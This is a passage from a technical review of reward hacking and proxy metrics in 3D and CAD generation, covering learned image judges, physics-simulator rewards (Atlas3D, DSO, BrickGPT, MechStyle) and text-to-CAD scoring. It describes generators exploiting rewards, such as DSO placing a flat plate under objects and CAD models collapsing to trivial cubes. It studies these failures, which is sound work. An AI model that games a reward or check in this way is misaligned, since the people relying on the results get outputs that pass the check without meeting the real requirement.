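These results support the remedy, but the researchers are testing their own method, and three of the four helped build both HyperScore and Rank2Score. They chose these two judges as rewards because the judges' scores agreed best with human ratings on MATE-3D and T23D-CompBench, two datasets from the same group. The held-out judges' scores are more important evidence because other teams built those judges.

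The user study shows that people prefer the new method to ordinary reward training. Ten participants ranked the results for each of 300 prompts, comparing GRPO and DiffusionNFT, each with and without the remedy. Versions with the full method took first place in 94% to 97% of cases. To support a claim of reward hacking, the study would also need to show that ordinary reward training made the objects worse than before, but it didn't include the untrained generator.

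None of the evaluators measures geometry directly either. CLIPScore, ImageReward and Qwen score renders, and Uni3D measures how well the object matches the text. Nobody counted repeated faces or missing legs, or compared the shapes with reference models. The only evidence on geometry is the trained judges' own geometry scores and a few pictures. In those pictures, averaging produced duplicated ears and missing parts, and the sequence did not.

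A good training order can prevent texture training from undoing earlier gains in geometry, but it can't correct errors in the geometry score. The same judge supplies all the rewards, so a fault it misses goes unpenalised at every stage. The Uni3D result is consistent with this. The other rows of that comparison match the full method's results, so the researchers probably used the remedy with Uni3D too, and the gain still didn't transfer. If Uni3D supplied only one score, though, there was no sequence to optimise.

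### What text-to-image training adds

Researchers have studied reward hacking more systematically in 2D images. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with different rewards. These included HPS, a judge of human preference from the same family as the reward in PSD. They also included an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present and a language model that judges whether the picture fits the prompt.

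Each reward mainly improved the scores related to it. Training on HPS produced bright, oversaturated pictures and lowered the scores for correct composition. Its metrics began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Rewards from the object detector and the language model led to plainer scenes with centred objects, and the aesthetic scores fell.

Structural faults appeared under every reward, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong, Kao and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, with structural faults in one image of each pair. HPS gave the intact image the higher score in 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 68% for ImageReward, counting ties as half, and only 42% for an aesthetic judge. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs,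 because a racket with a bent frame is still recognisable as a racket.

This finding probably carries over to 3D, because 3D researchers use some of the same judges. Reward3D is based on ImageReward, and PSD uses HPSv2.1 as its reward. A judge that doesn't penalize a duplicated limb in a picture probably won't penalize one in a render. The duplicated ears and broken stool legs in *OuroReward* look like the same kind of failure.

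Other parts of the comparison are less certain because a generator trained on 3D data may resist some of these faults, and several views could expose a distortion that one picture hides. The 3D runs were also much shorter, at 150 steps, so they can't show whether a collapse like the one under HPS would come later.

The effect of training also seems to depend on the generator's starting quality. After HPS training, GPT-4o's realism score rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro model but fell from 0.55 to 0.47 for the seven-billion-parameter model. This fits Neth's example, in which optimising the same proxy improves a poor starting point and worsens a good one. A reward that helps a weak 3D generator could therefore harm its stronger successor.

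### Other remedies

Combining judges as a defence had limited success in the image study. Training on HPS and the object detector together gave steadier improvements than either reward alone, but the oversaturated colours and structural faults remained because neither judge penalised them.

Hong, Kao and colleagues therefore added a judge for the missing property. They gave a vision-language model about 200 example images and automatically rewrote its instructions until it could distinguish intact images from faulty ones. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no" when asked if the image contains artefacts. This judge was correct on 80% of the pairs. Adding it to HPS training raised the small model's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. A 3D version could check several views for duplicate ears or broken legs, but it would need examples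 of each fault that matters, and training could shift towards faults that the examples don't cover.

Another common safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p_base)

where p_base is the distribution of the original generator's objects and p that of the trained one. In theory, the best solution is

p(x) ∝ p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

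Suppose the original generator makes intact chairs a thousand times as often as a certain kind of tangled chair. The tangled chair needs a reward advantage of about 6.9β (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9) to become equally common. A large β therefore protects well against strange objects that the original generator rarely made. It gives little protection against missing legs if the generator already omits them often, and it also holds back real improvements.

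DreamCS, a 2025 method, instead changes the judge by training a reward model on 3D data to improve geometry. Leng and colleagues point out that it still adds the reward the same way DreamReward does. Using 3D data should help with faults that pictures hide, but the reward is still a learned score, and the Uni3D experiment shows how far such a score can rise without a matching gain elsewhere. For some requirements, developers can avoid a learned score by taking the reward from a physics simulator, which can test whether a chair stands up.

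## Objects that look right but fall over or break

A physics simulator calculates how an object moves under gravity and contact, so it can score the object without relying on pictures. Developers use simulators to find objects that topple, fall apart or snap even though their renders look fine, and some also use the results for training. A test of whether an object stands in a simulator is much closer to what a user needs than a CLIP score. But it is still a proxy, and generators have produced objects that pass it with the wrong shape.

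### Why a few millimetres matter

An object's support area on flat ground is the smallest convex shape that contains every point where it touches the ground, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around a chair's four feet. The object can stand only if its centre of mass, the average position of its material weighted by mass, lies above this area. Otherwise gravity tips it over.

Suppose a figurine's centre of mass is h = 100 mm above the ground and d = 5 mm inside the front edge of its feet. It topples once somebody tilts it far enough to bring the centre of mass past that edge, at an angle of

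θ = arctan(d/h) = arctan(0.05) ≈ 2.9°

As the figurine tips forward, its centre of mass rises by only about 0.12 mm before it starts to fall, so a light push is enough to topple it. If the feet were 6 mm shorter at the front, the centre of mass would be 1 mm outside the support area and the figurine would fall without a push.

Renders contain very little information about whether a figurine will stand. If the figurine is 200 mm tall and fills a picture 224 pixels high, a 6 mm difference at the toes is about seven pixels. CLIP's score might change slightly, but there is no reason for it to favour the version that stands, because both versions make good pictures of a figurine. The distribution of weight inside the object doesn't show at all, so a lead ball hidden in the head would raise the centre of mass without changing the render.

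### Atlas3D: a simulator inside score distillation

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Atlas3D*, added a simulator to the optimisation itself. An ordinary SDS system such as Magic3D first makes a rough object. A refinement stage then adjusts the mesh with the SDS loss and several physical terms. For the main one, the program places the object upright on simulated ground, lets it settle until time T, and compares its final rotation R(T) with the identity matrix I, which means no rotation:

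L_stand = ‖R(T) − I‖²

The simulator is differentiable, so the program can calculate how moving each corner of the mesh would change the final tilt. This calculation is slow because the gradient has to pass back through every time step of the simulation, so the program includes the term only once every 10 optimisation steps.

A cone balanced on its tip could pass this test, because nothing in the simulation disturbs it. A further term tilts the object by a small angle in 20 directions and measures the height H of its centre of mass:

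L_stable = average over directions of max(0, H(upright) − H(tilted))

The loss is zero if tilting the object raises its centre of mass, because gravity then pulls it back, and positive if tilting lowers the centre of mass, because the object then keeps falling. (The printed formula subtracts the heights in the opposite order, which would penalise stable objects and contradict the explanation beside it.) Two other terms smooth the mesh. One of them acts only near the ground, because most objects that stand firmly have flat bottoms.

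Chen and colleagues tested the method on 107 DreamFusion prompts, leaving out those for which standing makes no sense, such as swans swimming in a pond. They measured how far each object's upward direction moved, averaged over two seconds of simulation. The mean was 0.389 for Magic3D and 0.060 for their method, equivalent to constant tilts of about 22° and 3°. The average CLIP score was also slightly lower for their method, at 25.36 compared with 25.78, so a developer choosing by CLIP score would have picked Magic3D, whose objects tilted more.

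They also started six of the objects at small random tilts, with 100 trials for each of 13 maximum angles. The Magic3D versions fell even when they started perfectly upright. The table compares goose objects made with and without the L_stable term. The angles are based on the assumption that the published limits are in radians, as elsewhere in the paper.

| Largest starting tilt | With L_stable | Without L_stable |
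|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6° | 100% | 97% |
| 1.1° | 99% | 71% |
| 2.3° | 69% | 62% |
| 4.6° | 40% | 23% |

Without any starting tilt, the two geese get the same result in the test. Even the better goose often falls at tilts that careless handling could easily cause.

The strongest evidence comes from physical objects. The team printed Atlas3D and Magic3D versions of eight figures, including a horse, an egg and a piece of broccoli. Ten people each tried to stand every figure on a table five times. They succeeded in 92.25% of 400 attempts with the Atlas3D versions and 7% of 400 with the Magic3D versions. A remote-controlled robot arm succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts with the Atlas3D versions and 2 of 32 with the Magic3D versions. These results show that simulated stability can carry over to real objects, but eight figures are too few to estimate how often it does, and the paper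 doesn't explain how the team chose them.

Simpler repairs don't always work. Slicing a flat base onto the mesh fails if the centre of mass isn't above the new base. An older method, Make It Stand, moves the centre of mass but keeps the supporting surface fixed. One leg of a goose generated by Magic3D was shorter than the other, so Make It Stand balanced the goose on one foot and distorted its body. Atlas3D could bring both feet to the ground because it changed the feet and the body together. But it can move every vertex of the mesh, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may cause distortions.

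### DSO: training a generator on simulated falls

Feed-forward generators have the same problem. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, gave TRELLIS images of 65 plants, animals and characters whose reference shapes stand up in a simulator. The generated objects stood in 85.1% of cases. The rate varied with the kind of object, falling to 67.5% with photographs of alarm clocks and 44.4% with photographs of motorcycles on their kickstands.

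Li and colleagues trained TRELLIS to do better without showing it any correct shapes. They rendered six images of each of about 13,000 existing 3D objects and had TRELLIS generate four objects from each image, or 312,000 in total. They then placed each generated object upright on flat ground in the simulator MuJoCo and labeled it 1 if it ended up tilted by less than 20° and 0 otherwise. About 72,000 objects (23%) received a 1, far below the 85.1% in the test, perhaps because the team had picked categories with many two-legged and slender shapes.

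The labels then serve as the training signal. In the simpler of two versions, direct reward optimisation (DRO), the loss is

L_DRO = E[ w(t) · (2o − 1) · ‖ε̂ − ε‖² ]

This is the ordinary diffusion loss with a plus or minus sign in front, applied to TRELLIS's encoding of the coarse shape instead of a picture. The sign is positive for an object that stood, so training makes the generator better at removing noise from that object, and negative for one that fell, so training makes it worse. The other version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of objects generated from the same image, one that stood and one that fell.

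The simulator runs only before training, so it doesn't need to be differentiable. Its labels would provide poor gradients anyway, since an object that barely falls gets the same label as one that falls immediately. The finished generator runs without simulation and takes about 10 seconds per object, compared with two hours for Atlas3D.

The table gives the results for 780 images of the 65 test objects, none of which were in the training set. The F-score and Chamfer distance both measure how closely a shape matches the reference. A closer match has a higher F-score and a lower Chamfer distance.

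| Method | Objects that stood | Average tilt | Chamfer distance | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRELLIS | 85.1% | 14.14° | 0.0485 | 73.12 |
| TRELLIS, trained further on standing objects only | 89.5% | 10.22° | 0.0440 | 76.17 |
| TRELLIS with DPO | 95.1% | 5.42° | 0.0480 | 73.62 |
| TRELLIS with DRO | 99.0% | 1.88° | 0.0440 | 76.17 |
| Atlas3D | 69.4% | 32.86° | – | – |

Training on both outcomes clearly works better than training on the successes alone. Shape fidelity held steady under DPO and seemed to improve under DRO. But two rows have the same shape scores to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. The DRO figures are probably the correct ones, because a separate DRO run had similar scores (0.0455 and 76.05). That run started from 1,000 descriptions that GPT-4 wrote and an image generator turned into pictures. Of its test objects, 97.6% stood, so the method works without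 existing 3D models.

Atlas3D did worse here than in its own tests. Li and colleagues ran it once per object, using text descriptions of the objects, and report that it sometimes added extra limbs. Atlas3D is a rival to their own method, but the extra limbs are consistent with the distortions that the Atlas3D team had warned about.

A stability rate can mislead when it leaves out failed runs, as in the comparison with PhysComp, another method that optimises each object separately. On 11 difficult objects, 80.3% of PhysComp's results stood, compared with 54.5% of the TRELLIS objects it started from. However, PhysComp produced a result in only 46.2% of runs, so only about 37% of all runs ended with a standing object. Its F-score was also much lower than that of TRELLIS (53.73 compared with 72.48). The 30-minute limit on each run may have disadvantaged PhysComp, which ran far more slowly on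 this team's hardware than its developers had reported.

DSO improved results less for real photographs. The share of objects that stood rose from 67.5% to 85.0% for alarm clocks and from 44.4% to 58.1% for motorcycles, so about two in five motorcycles still fell over. The paper also shows photographs of printed objects standing up, but it gives no count of successes and failures.

### A flat plate under the object

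Li and colleagues also measured shape fidelity, because a generator could pass the stability test by turning everything into a cube. When they trained the DPO version for too long, stability kept improving while the shapes got much worse. Eventually the generator "cheated", in the paper's word, by putting a flat plate under the object.

The simulator's result is correct here, because an object on a plate does stand. The reward is accurate but leaves out the requirement that the shape match the image, whereas reward hacking of a learned judge usually depends on the judge's mistakes. Whether the plate is a fault also depends on the user. Someone printing a figurine might add a base anyway, but a game studio can't use a motorcycle with a plate attached to its wheels. Whether the flatter bottoms and altered feet in Atlas3D are faults depends on the user in the same way.

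The plate appeared even though DPO includes a penalty for moving away from the original generator. The penalty may have done little to prevent this because many 3D models of figures have a base, so the original generator probably made some plates already.

Developers need to measure stability and shape separately. Across 800 TRELLIS objects, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between Chamfer distance and final tilt. This makes sense because Chamfer distance averages over the whole surface, while a few millimetres at the feet can decide whether the object falls. For the same reason, a small plate may hardly change the Chamfer distance, so somebody should also look at the objects.

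### What the simulations assume

DSO treats every object as rigid and uniformly dense, and it starts each one upright on flat ground. The assumption about density matters most for objects that rely on a hidden weight. A floor lamp with a heavy foot may fall over in the simulation even if its shape is perfect, and training would then push the generator towards a wider foot than the picture shows. Li and colleagues removed 35 of their original 100 test objects because the reference shapes themselves didn't stand, so failing the test doesn't always mean the shape is wrong.

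Printing can also move the centre of mass. Home printers usually make a solid shell and fill the inside with a sparse lattice, so a thin leg may be almost solid while a thick body is mostly air. This often makes the object more stable by lightening the top, but it can make it less stable when the widest part is at the bottom.

The 20° limit is generous. A chair with four legs at the corners of a 400 mm square, one of them 50 mm too short, would tip about 10° towards the short leg and come to rest, and DSO would label it stable. The average tilt in the table is a useful addition because it would be higher if such cases were common.

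Some of these assumptions are easy to change. Chen and colleagues optimised objects to stand on a 10° slope and on a sphere by replacing the ground in their simulator. They also checked their results in a second simulator that models contact differently. The second simulator serves as a held-out evaluator, since an object that relies on a numerical quirk of one simulator is less likely to stand in another. This check does not protect against assumptions that both simulators share, such as rigidity.

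### Bricks that hold together

An object made of several pieces can also come apart at the joints. Pun, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this with toy bricks in *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text*. Their system, BrickGPT, is a small language model that writes a design one brick at a time, giving each brick's size and position. They trained it on more than 47,000 stable designs from 21 object categories.

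To test a design, a solver looks for forces between the bricks under which every brick is at rest, meaning that the forces on it and their turning effects both add up to zero. Friction at the studs can hold only a limited load, F_T, which the team set at 0.98 newtons (roughly the weight of 100 grams). If D is the largest load that friction has to carry at a brick's connections, the brick's stability score is

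s = (F_T − D) / F_T

The score is zero if the forces can't balance or D exceeds the limit, and one such brick makes the whole design unstable.

BrickGPT checks immediately whether each new brick has an allowed size and a free position. It tests stability only when the design is complete, because many sound designs are unstable halfway through. If the design fails, the program finds the earliest unstable brick, deletes it and everything placed after it, and continues from there. The median was two rollbacks and 41 seconds per design.

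The next table gives results for 250 prompts. The team used its own algorithm to convert the other generators' meshes into bricks, which may account for some of those generators' failures. The CLIP scores cover only valid designs, those without overlapping or impossible bricks.

| System | Valid | Stable | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrickGPT without any checks | 37.2% | 12.8% | 0.329 |
| BrickGPT without rollback | 100% | 24.0% | 0.322 |
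| BrickGPT | 100% | 98.8% | 0.324 |
| Hunyuan3D-2, converted to bricks | 100% | 75.2% | 0.324 |
| XCube, converted to bricks | 100% | 75.2% | 0.322 |
| LGM, converted to bricks | 100% | 25.2% | 0.300 |

In BrickGPT, rollback quadrupled the share of stable designs but changed the CLIP score by only 0.002. The version without checks had the best CLIP score, although only about a third of its valid designs were stable. Hunyuan3D-2 had the same CLIP score as the full BrickGPT system, but a quarter of Hunyuan3D-2's designs would collapse.

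The rollbacks don't seem to have favoured squat, simple shapes at the expense of matching the prompt. Similarity to the reference designs in DINOv2 features was 0.882 without rollback and 0.880 with it. But the 98.8% comes from the same solver that triggers rollbacks, so it mostly shows that the search usually finds a design that passes the solver's check. People and a pair of robot arms built some of the designs, which supports the solver's results, though the paper gives no success rate for building.

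"Stable" also means something narrower here than in Atlas3D. The lowest bricks are attached to a fixed baseplate, so a design whose centre of mass lies outside its support area can still pass if the studs hold. The designs are also coarse, using only eight types of brick on a 20 × 20 × 20 grid.

Running a full simulation for every candidate is slow, so a faster substitute is useful. *StackGen3D* (2026) generates stacks of loose blocks that should match given silhouettes. A single attempt matched them with an intersection over union of 0.967, but later simulation still found physical failures. While generating, the system measures only how far the boxes around neighbouring blocks overlap. Choosing the best of 10 attempts by this measure improved stability by 27.1%, with almost no change in the silhouettes. With more than 10 attempts, the overlap kept shrinking but stability no longer rose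 consistently, because blocks that barely overlap can still be badly balanced.

### Strength after a change of style

Rigid-body simulators can't detect a part that snaps, because they assume that objects never bend. Engineers use finite element analysis (FEA), which divides the object into thousands of small pieces and calculates the stress in each. *MechStyle* (Faruqi, Nisser and colleagues, 2025) applied FEA to 30 popular printable models from the website Thingiverse, each restyled with six text prompts such as "brick", "cactus" and "crochet". All 30 models were structurally sound before restyling. The restyling program moves the surface and changes its colours to increase the CLIP similarity between renders of the object and the prompt.

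The team then simulated dropping each of the 180 results, made of the common printing plastic PLA, from 1.5 metres onto a hard floor. An object failed if the stress anywhere exceeded 45.6 megapascals, the level at which PLA deforms permanently. 25.55% of the objects passed. Stress in a pen holder in the "brick" style reached four times the limit because the new ridges weakened its thin walls. The same pen holder passed in the "green" style, which barely changed its shape, and a thicker phone stand passed in the "brick" style.

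MechStyle runs the stress analysis during the restyling and restricts further changes where the material is close to failing. In the simplest version, the program multiplies each surface point's next movement by

m = 1 − (stress at the point / critical stress)

A point moves freely when it has no stress and stops when its stress reaches the critical level. The team set this level at a fifth of the material's limit as a safety margin. Other versions reduce movement more sharply or freeze a point once its stress reaches the original model's maximum.

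A restyling step takes under three seconds, but an analysis takes 4.6 minutes on average, so analysing all 200 steps would take more than 15 hours. The program therefore runs the analysis only at selected steps, for example when a point has moved by more than a tenth of the local wall thickness. Across 12 combinations of settings, between 80.2% and 100% of the objects survived the simulated drop, and three combinations reached 100%.

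Faruqi and colleagues found no significant difference in the CLIP-based style score between these objects and the freely restyled ones. They conclude that the protection doesn't reduce the quality of the style. The result also shows that the score barely reflects strength, since objects that break scored about the same as objects that survive.

The style score may instead have stayed steady because MechStyle restricts movement of the surface but not changes of colour, so it can still paint bricks on areas it can no longer reshape. CLIP might still give the painted version a high score, as it did with DreamFusion's flat geometry. In the extreme case, freezing the whole shape and changing only its colour would give a perfect survival rate. The published examples still show some relief, but textureless renders would better test how much of the style remains in the shape.

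All the survival rates come from simulation. The team printed several examples, including a pair of glasses and a pill box, but reports no rate for real drops. A drop test also doesn't show whether a shelf bracket can carry a steady load or a clip can bend thousands of times. Faruqi and colleagues point out that strength also depends on the printing method and its settings, which they leave out of their analysis. Printed parts often split between layers more easily than they tear within one, so the same part can be strong or weak depending on how it was oriented in the printer.

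A printable object must also meet requirements that drop and balance tests don't measure. Its surface must enclose a definite volume, its walls must be thick enough for the printer to produce, and overhanging parts may need temporary supports. The finished part may also need exact dimensions.

### Assets for simulators

Robotics developers need objects that work inside a simulator, such as a cabinet with a door that a virtual robot can open. Simulators often represent the door by an invisible, simplified body, which can swing open while the visible door stays shut, so a simulation can succeed even though the visible object fails. *PhysAg3D* (2026) therefore records the movement of the simplified body, the angle of the joint and the response of the visible surface as separate observations. It uses renders to judge appearance and MuJoCo to judge movement, and marks each requirement as passed,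 failed, inconclusive or not assessed. After any change to the object, earlier simulation results no longer count. This method makes it harder to overlook a missing physical test when the render looks good.

*EmbodiedStudio* (2026), which builds whole scenes for training robots, measured the effect of removing simulator feedback. The physics score fell from 79.84 to 60.38. The scores for matching the request and for readiness each stayed within 1.2 points across the versions tested, so a developer checking only the match score would have missed the drop.

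But simulator feedback alone wasn't enough. When the program that wrote the scene received the simulation results but no separate reviewer checked its work, the physics score was 59.35, about as low as without the simulator. The reviewer may have caught faults that the first program overlooked or accepted. *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026), a survey, warns that such repair loops are resource-intensive and limited by the quality of their evaluators.

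## Text-to-CAD: parts with the wrong dimensions or features

Many figurines can satisfy the same prompt, but a machine part usually has to match its specification exactly. Engineers define such parts in computer-aided design (CAD) software, and text-to-CAD systems generate CAD models from written descriptions. A program can check many of the requirements directly, which makes errors in the usual scores easier to find.

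### What a CAD model contains

A mesh approximates a round hole with a ring of flat triangles. Nothing in the file identifies the ring as a hole or records its diameter. A CAD model usually contains a boundary representation (B-rep), which lists the solid's faces, edges and corner points and records how they connect. Each face has an exact mathematical form, such as a plane or a cylinder of a given radius.

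Many CAD models also keep the steps that produced the shape. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) notes that these steps, along with the constraints and dependencies between features, make a design editable. An engineer can change a hole's diameter from 6 to 8 mm, and the software rebuilds the part.

Language models write these steps either as command sequences or as ordinary code. A typical command sequence draws a flat outline and extrudes it (stretches it into a solid). According to *BenchCAD* (2026), the DeepCAD dataset encodes 178,000 parts as such commands, and Text2CAD later added 660,000 written descriptions. Many newer systems write Python code for a CAD library such as CadQuery. For a plate with holes, the code draws a rectangle, extrudes it, marks points on the top face and cuts a hole at each. CAD software then runs the code to produce the B-rep.

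### A plate without its holes

Suppose a user asks for a 100 × 60 × 10 mm plate with four 6 mm through-holes for bolts. The generator gets the outer dimensions right but leaves out the holes, so the user can't bolt the plate on.

The solid plate has a volume of 60,000 mm³, and the four holes should have removed 4 × π × 3² × 10 ≈ 1,131 mm³. The intersection over union (IoU) with the correct plate is therefore

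IoU = (60,000 − 1,131) / 60,000 ≈ 0.981

A second plate has all four holes in the right places but is 0.2 mm too thick, which would not matter for most uses. Its IoU is 10/10.2 ≈ 0.980, slightly lower than that of the plate without holes. A third plate, with four holes in entirely the wrong places, has an IoU of 0.962.

Chamfer distance gives a similar result, because the surfaces of the correct plate and the solid one coincide almost everywhere. The main exceptions are the walls of the missing holes, which make up about 5% of the correct plate's surface and are on average 2.5 mm from the solid plate's surface. Adding the average distances in both directions gives about 0.135 mm for the plate without holes and 0.150 mm for the slightly thick one, so the unusable plate again scores better. Some CAD papers, including *TraceCAD* (2026), square the distances before averaging them. This reverses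 the order, but a plate with all its holes would still score as badly as the solid one if it were about 1 mm too thick.

CLIP similarity is even less suited to the task. If the plate fills a picture 224 pixels wide, each hole is about 13 pixels across when seen from above and invisible from the side. CLIP might detect that the plate has holes, but it can't measure them. A 5 mm hole would be only about 2 pixels narrower, and the picture has no scale.

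### Why small features hardly affect the score

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DrawScore*, derived a general rule for how much a local fault lowers a score. If the fault has size s and the part has size L, its weight is roughly proportional to

(s/L)^(k + q)

where k is the dimension of whatever the score averages over, and q is 1 if the penalty grows with distance and 0 if it is all or nothing. IoU averages over a volume with an all-or-nothing penalty (3 + 0), while Chamfer distance averages over a surface with a growing penalty (2 + 1). Both exponents are 3, so halving a fault's size in every direction cuts its weight to an eighth. The team tested this by removing a hole of six different sizes from a part, and the measured exponents were within 0.2 of the predicted ones.

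Their own metric, DrawScore, compares engineering drawings instead. It projects both parts into front, top and right views, including hidden lines, and measures how well the lines coincide. The final score is the lowest of the three view scores. The exponent is 1, so small features keep much more of their weight. If the holes form a rectangular pattern, the formula gives about 0.88 for the plate without holes and 0.99 for the slightly thick one, which is the right order.

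Chen and colleagues applied both scores to 1,188 valid parts from six configurations of CAD-writing agents. Of the 1,007 parts with an IoU of at least 0.95, 190 (18.9%) had a DrawScore below 0.95. Only 10 of the 827 parts with a DrawScore of at least 0.95 had an IoU below that level. The 18.9% isn't a rate of unusable parts, because the same threshold is stricter on DrawScore. The team did find local errors among those 190 parts, though. DrawScore can also miss errors. Filling in the opening of a wheel changes a large volume but hardly any lines, and the three views can leave the shape of an internal cavity unclear.

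Other measures detect particular faults. Hausdorff distance, the largest deviation between two surfaces, is 5 mm for the plate whether one hole is missing or all four. *CAD-WAM* (2026) also compares the Euler characteristic, a number that depends on how many holes pass through a solid. It is 2 for the plate with no holes and −6 for the correct one, but it doesn't depend on the holes' size or position. For products with several parts, *ASSEMCAD* (2026) points out that Chamfer distance doesn't account for which part a point belongs to, which parts touch or how they can move.

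### BRepCLIP: a similarity score for boundary surfaces

All these measures need a reference part, which a user with only a text prompt doesn't have. *BRepCLIP* (Usama, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the prompt with the B-rep directly. One network converts points sampled from the part's faces into tokens, and another does the same for its edges. The program adds each token's position and type, such as cylinder or straight line, and a third network combines everything into one vector. Training on 400,000 captioned CAD models moved this vector close to CLIP's vectors for the part's caption and renders. The score is the similarity between the part's vector and the prompt's.

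To test the score, the team paired 10,000 CAD models with their correct captions, slightly corrupted captions and completely wrong ones. Slight corruption lowered BRepCLIP's score by 17.71%, compared with 2.78% for CLIP and 4.54% for LongCLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts. Completely wrong captions lowered the score by 104.17% for BRepCLIP, 25.00% for CLIP and 18.18% for LongCLIP.

These percentages exaggerate BRepCLIP's advantage, because CLIP gives even unrelated pairs a clearly positive score, so its score can't fall as far. Dividing the drop for slight corruption by the drop for a wrong caption gives 17% for BRepCLIP, 11% for CLIP and 25% for LongCLIP, which makes LongCLIP the most sensitive of the three by this measure. A more useful test would count how often each model scores the correct caption higher than the corrupted one.

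Usama and colleagues also scored the output of several text-to-CAD methods on 15,000 examples. Five CAD designers and a GPT model rated from 0 to 10 how well the parts matched their captions.

| Method | Human rating | GPT rating | BRepCLIP | CLIP | Chamfer distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original parts | 9.7 | 9.8 | 0.61 | 0.37 | – |
| CADFusion | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 56.36 |
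| Text2CQ (Q3B) | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 68.15 |
| Text2CQ (GL) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 71.27 |
| Text2CQ (CG) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 77.91 |
| Text2CAD | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 86.54 |
| Cadrille | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 155.80 |
| DeepCAD | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 86.54 |

BRepCLIP ranks the seven methods in the same order as the designers, apart from one tie. CLIP puts the designers' favourite, CADFusion, in fourth place. But Chamfer distance does almost as well as BRepCLIP, with one tie and one pair in the wrong order, so the table is weak evidence for the paper's claim that BRepCLIP is also more reliable than Chamfer distance. (The identical distances for DeepCAD and Text2CAD may be a copying error.)

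This again ranks methods rather than individual parts, and the designers saw only renders. Some of the paper's captions give proportions, such as a length 0.3 times the height, but the published examples include no measurements in millimetres. BRepCLIP may well detect that the plate has no cylindrical faces, but it probably can't distinguish a 6 mm hole from a 5 mm one.

### Measuring the part with executable tests

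The most direct way to check a 6 mm hole is to measure it. *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with short programs that query the B-rep. For the plate, a test could check that the part is a single solid with four cylindrical faces of radius 3 mm. In one of the paper's examples, a disc should have had four holes, but they broke through its edge and became open slots. The part failed the test because it had eight cylindrical faces instead of five.

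The benchmark has 200 parts, each with a short and a detailed prompt, and 5,937 tests in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tests from the prompts. The team then ran them on deliberately damaged versions of the correct parts and had the model improve the tests that missed the damage. On a new set of damaged parts, the finished tests caught 73.0% of the faults for short prompts and 78.7% for detailed ones, so a part can pass every test and still be wrong.

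Even so, the tests matched human judgments better than the other metrics did. Five experts judged whether 125 generated parts matched their prompts. A randomly chosen accepted part scored higher on the tests than a randomly chosen rejected one 84.8% of the time. The figure was 67.4% for Chamfer distance, 59% for CLIP and 68% for a vision-language judge. Guessing would give 50%.

### Agents that check their own renders

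Many CAD agents inspect renders of their work before delivering it. In *Generating CAD Code with Vision-Language Models for 3D Designs* (2024), a vision-language model turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions, answers them from renders and suggests corrections to the code. *Seek-CAD* (2025) compares a render with the reasoning behind the design. In *ArtisanCAD* (2026), a model examines eight views at once and lists missing structures and wrong proportions. The agent revises the design until it passes or the attempts run out.

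The stopping rule makes the visual check a proxy, because the agent won't fix a fault that doesn't show in the renders. Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn in *MUSE* that pictures can hide internal joints and small gaps between parts. Even a visible fault can be hard to repair. *CADReview* (2025) found that existing models struggle to connect the shapes in a picture with the code that produced them.

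Mallis and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 did better when it was also shown renders of each part. When the model could only run its code and correct errors, 48.0% of its parts passed every test for the detailed prompts. With four renders of each part as well, 48.5% passed, a difference of one part in 200. On the short prompts, the rate stayed at 69.5%. The comparison covers only one model, and the team didn't pursue the question further because of the cost.

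Letting the agent write and run its own tests worked better. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, tests and printed measurements raised the pass rate from 58.0% to 62.5% on detailed prompts and from 71.5% to 81.0% on short ones. In one case, a test showed that a part was two separate solids, and the agent moved the pieces until they overlapped. GPT-5.2 gained less, 3.5 and 0.5 points respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have had an advantage because it also wrote the benchmark's tests and may interpret an ambiguous prompt the same way in both roles.

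### Rewards for valid code and overlapping volume

Reinforcement learning suits text-to-CAD because a computer can run each generated program and score the result. *CME-CAD* (2025) and *From Intent to Execution* (2025) reward the model both for code that runs and for IoU. *Ortho2CAD* (2026), which works from engineering drawings, uses IoU as the reward and gives zero if the code fails.

*ConCAD* (2026) warns that rewarding only valid code drives the model towards trivial shapes whose code always runs, such as a plain cube, and calls this reward hacking. It also warns that rewarding constraints in the code without executing it tends to produce elaborate scripts that don't run. Its reward therefore combines execution, code constraints and IoU.

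Chen and colleagues tested several rewards on the same small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, and evaluated the results on 153 parts. Surface F-score measures how much of the two surfaces lies within a small distance of each other, and edge Chamfer distance compares only sharp edges.

| Reward | Valid parts | IoU | Surface F-score | Edge Chamfer distance (lower is better) | DrawScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
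| Before reinforcement learning | 75.2% | 0.338 | 0.307 | 81.39 | 0.242 |
| Validity only | 86.9% | 0.358 | 0.191 | 74.26 | 0.199 |
| IoU | 93.5% | 0.484 | 0.407 | 54.29 | 0.263 |
| Edge Chamfer distance | 84.3% | 0.376 | 0.313 | 71.60 | 0.220 |
| DrawScore | 89.5% | 0.445 | 0.369 | 53.25 | 0.272 |

The validity reward produced more valid parts but lowered both the surface F-score and DrawScore. Chen and colleagues conclude that the parts had become coarser, which is a milder failure than a collapse into cubes. The validity run was also half as long as the others.

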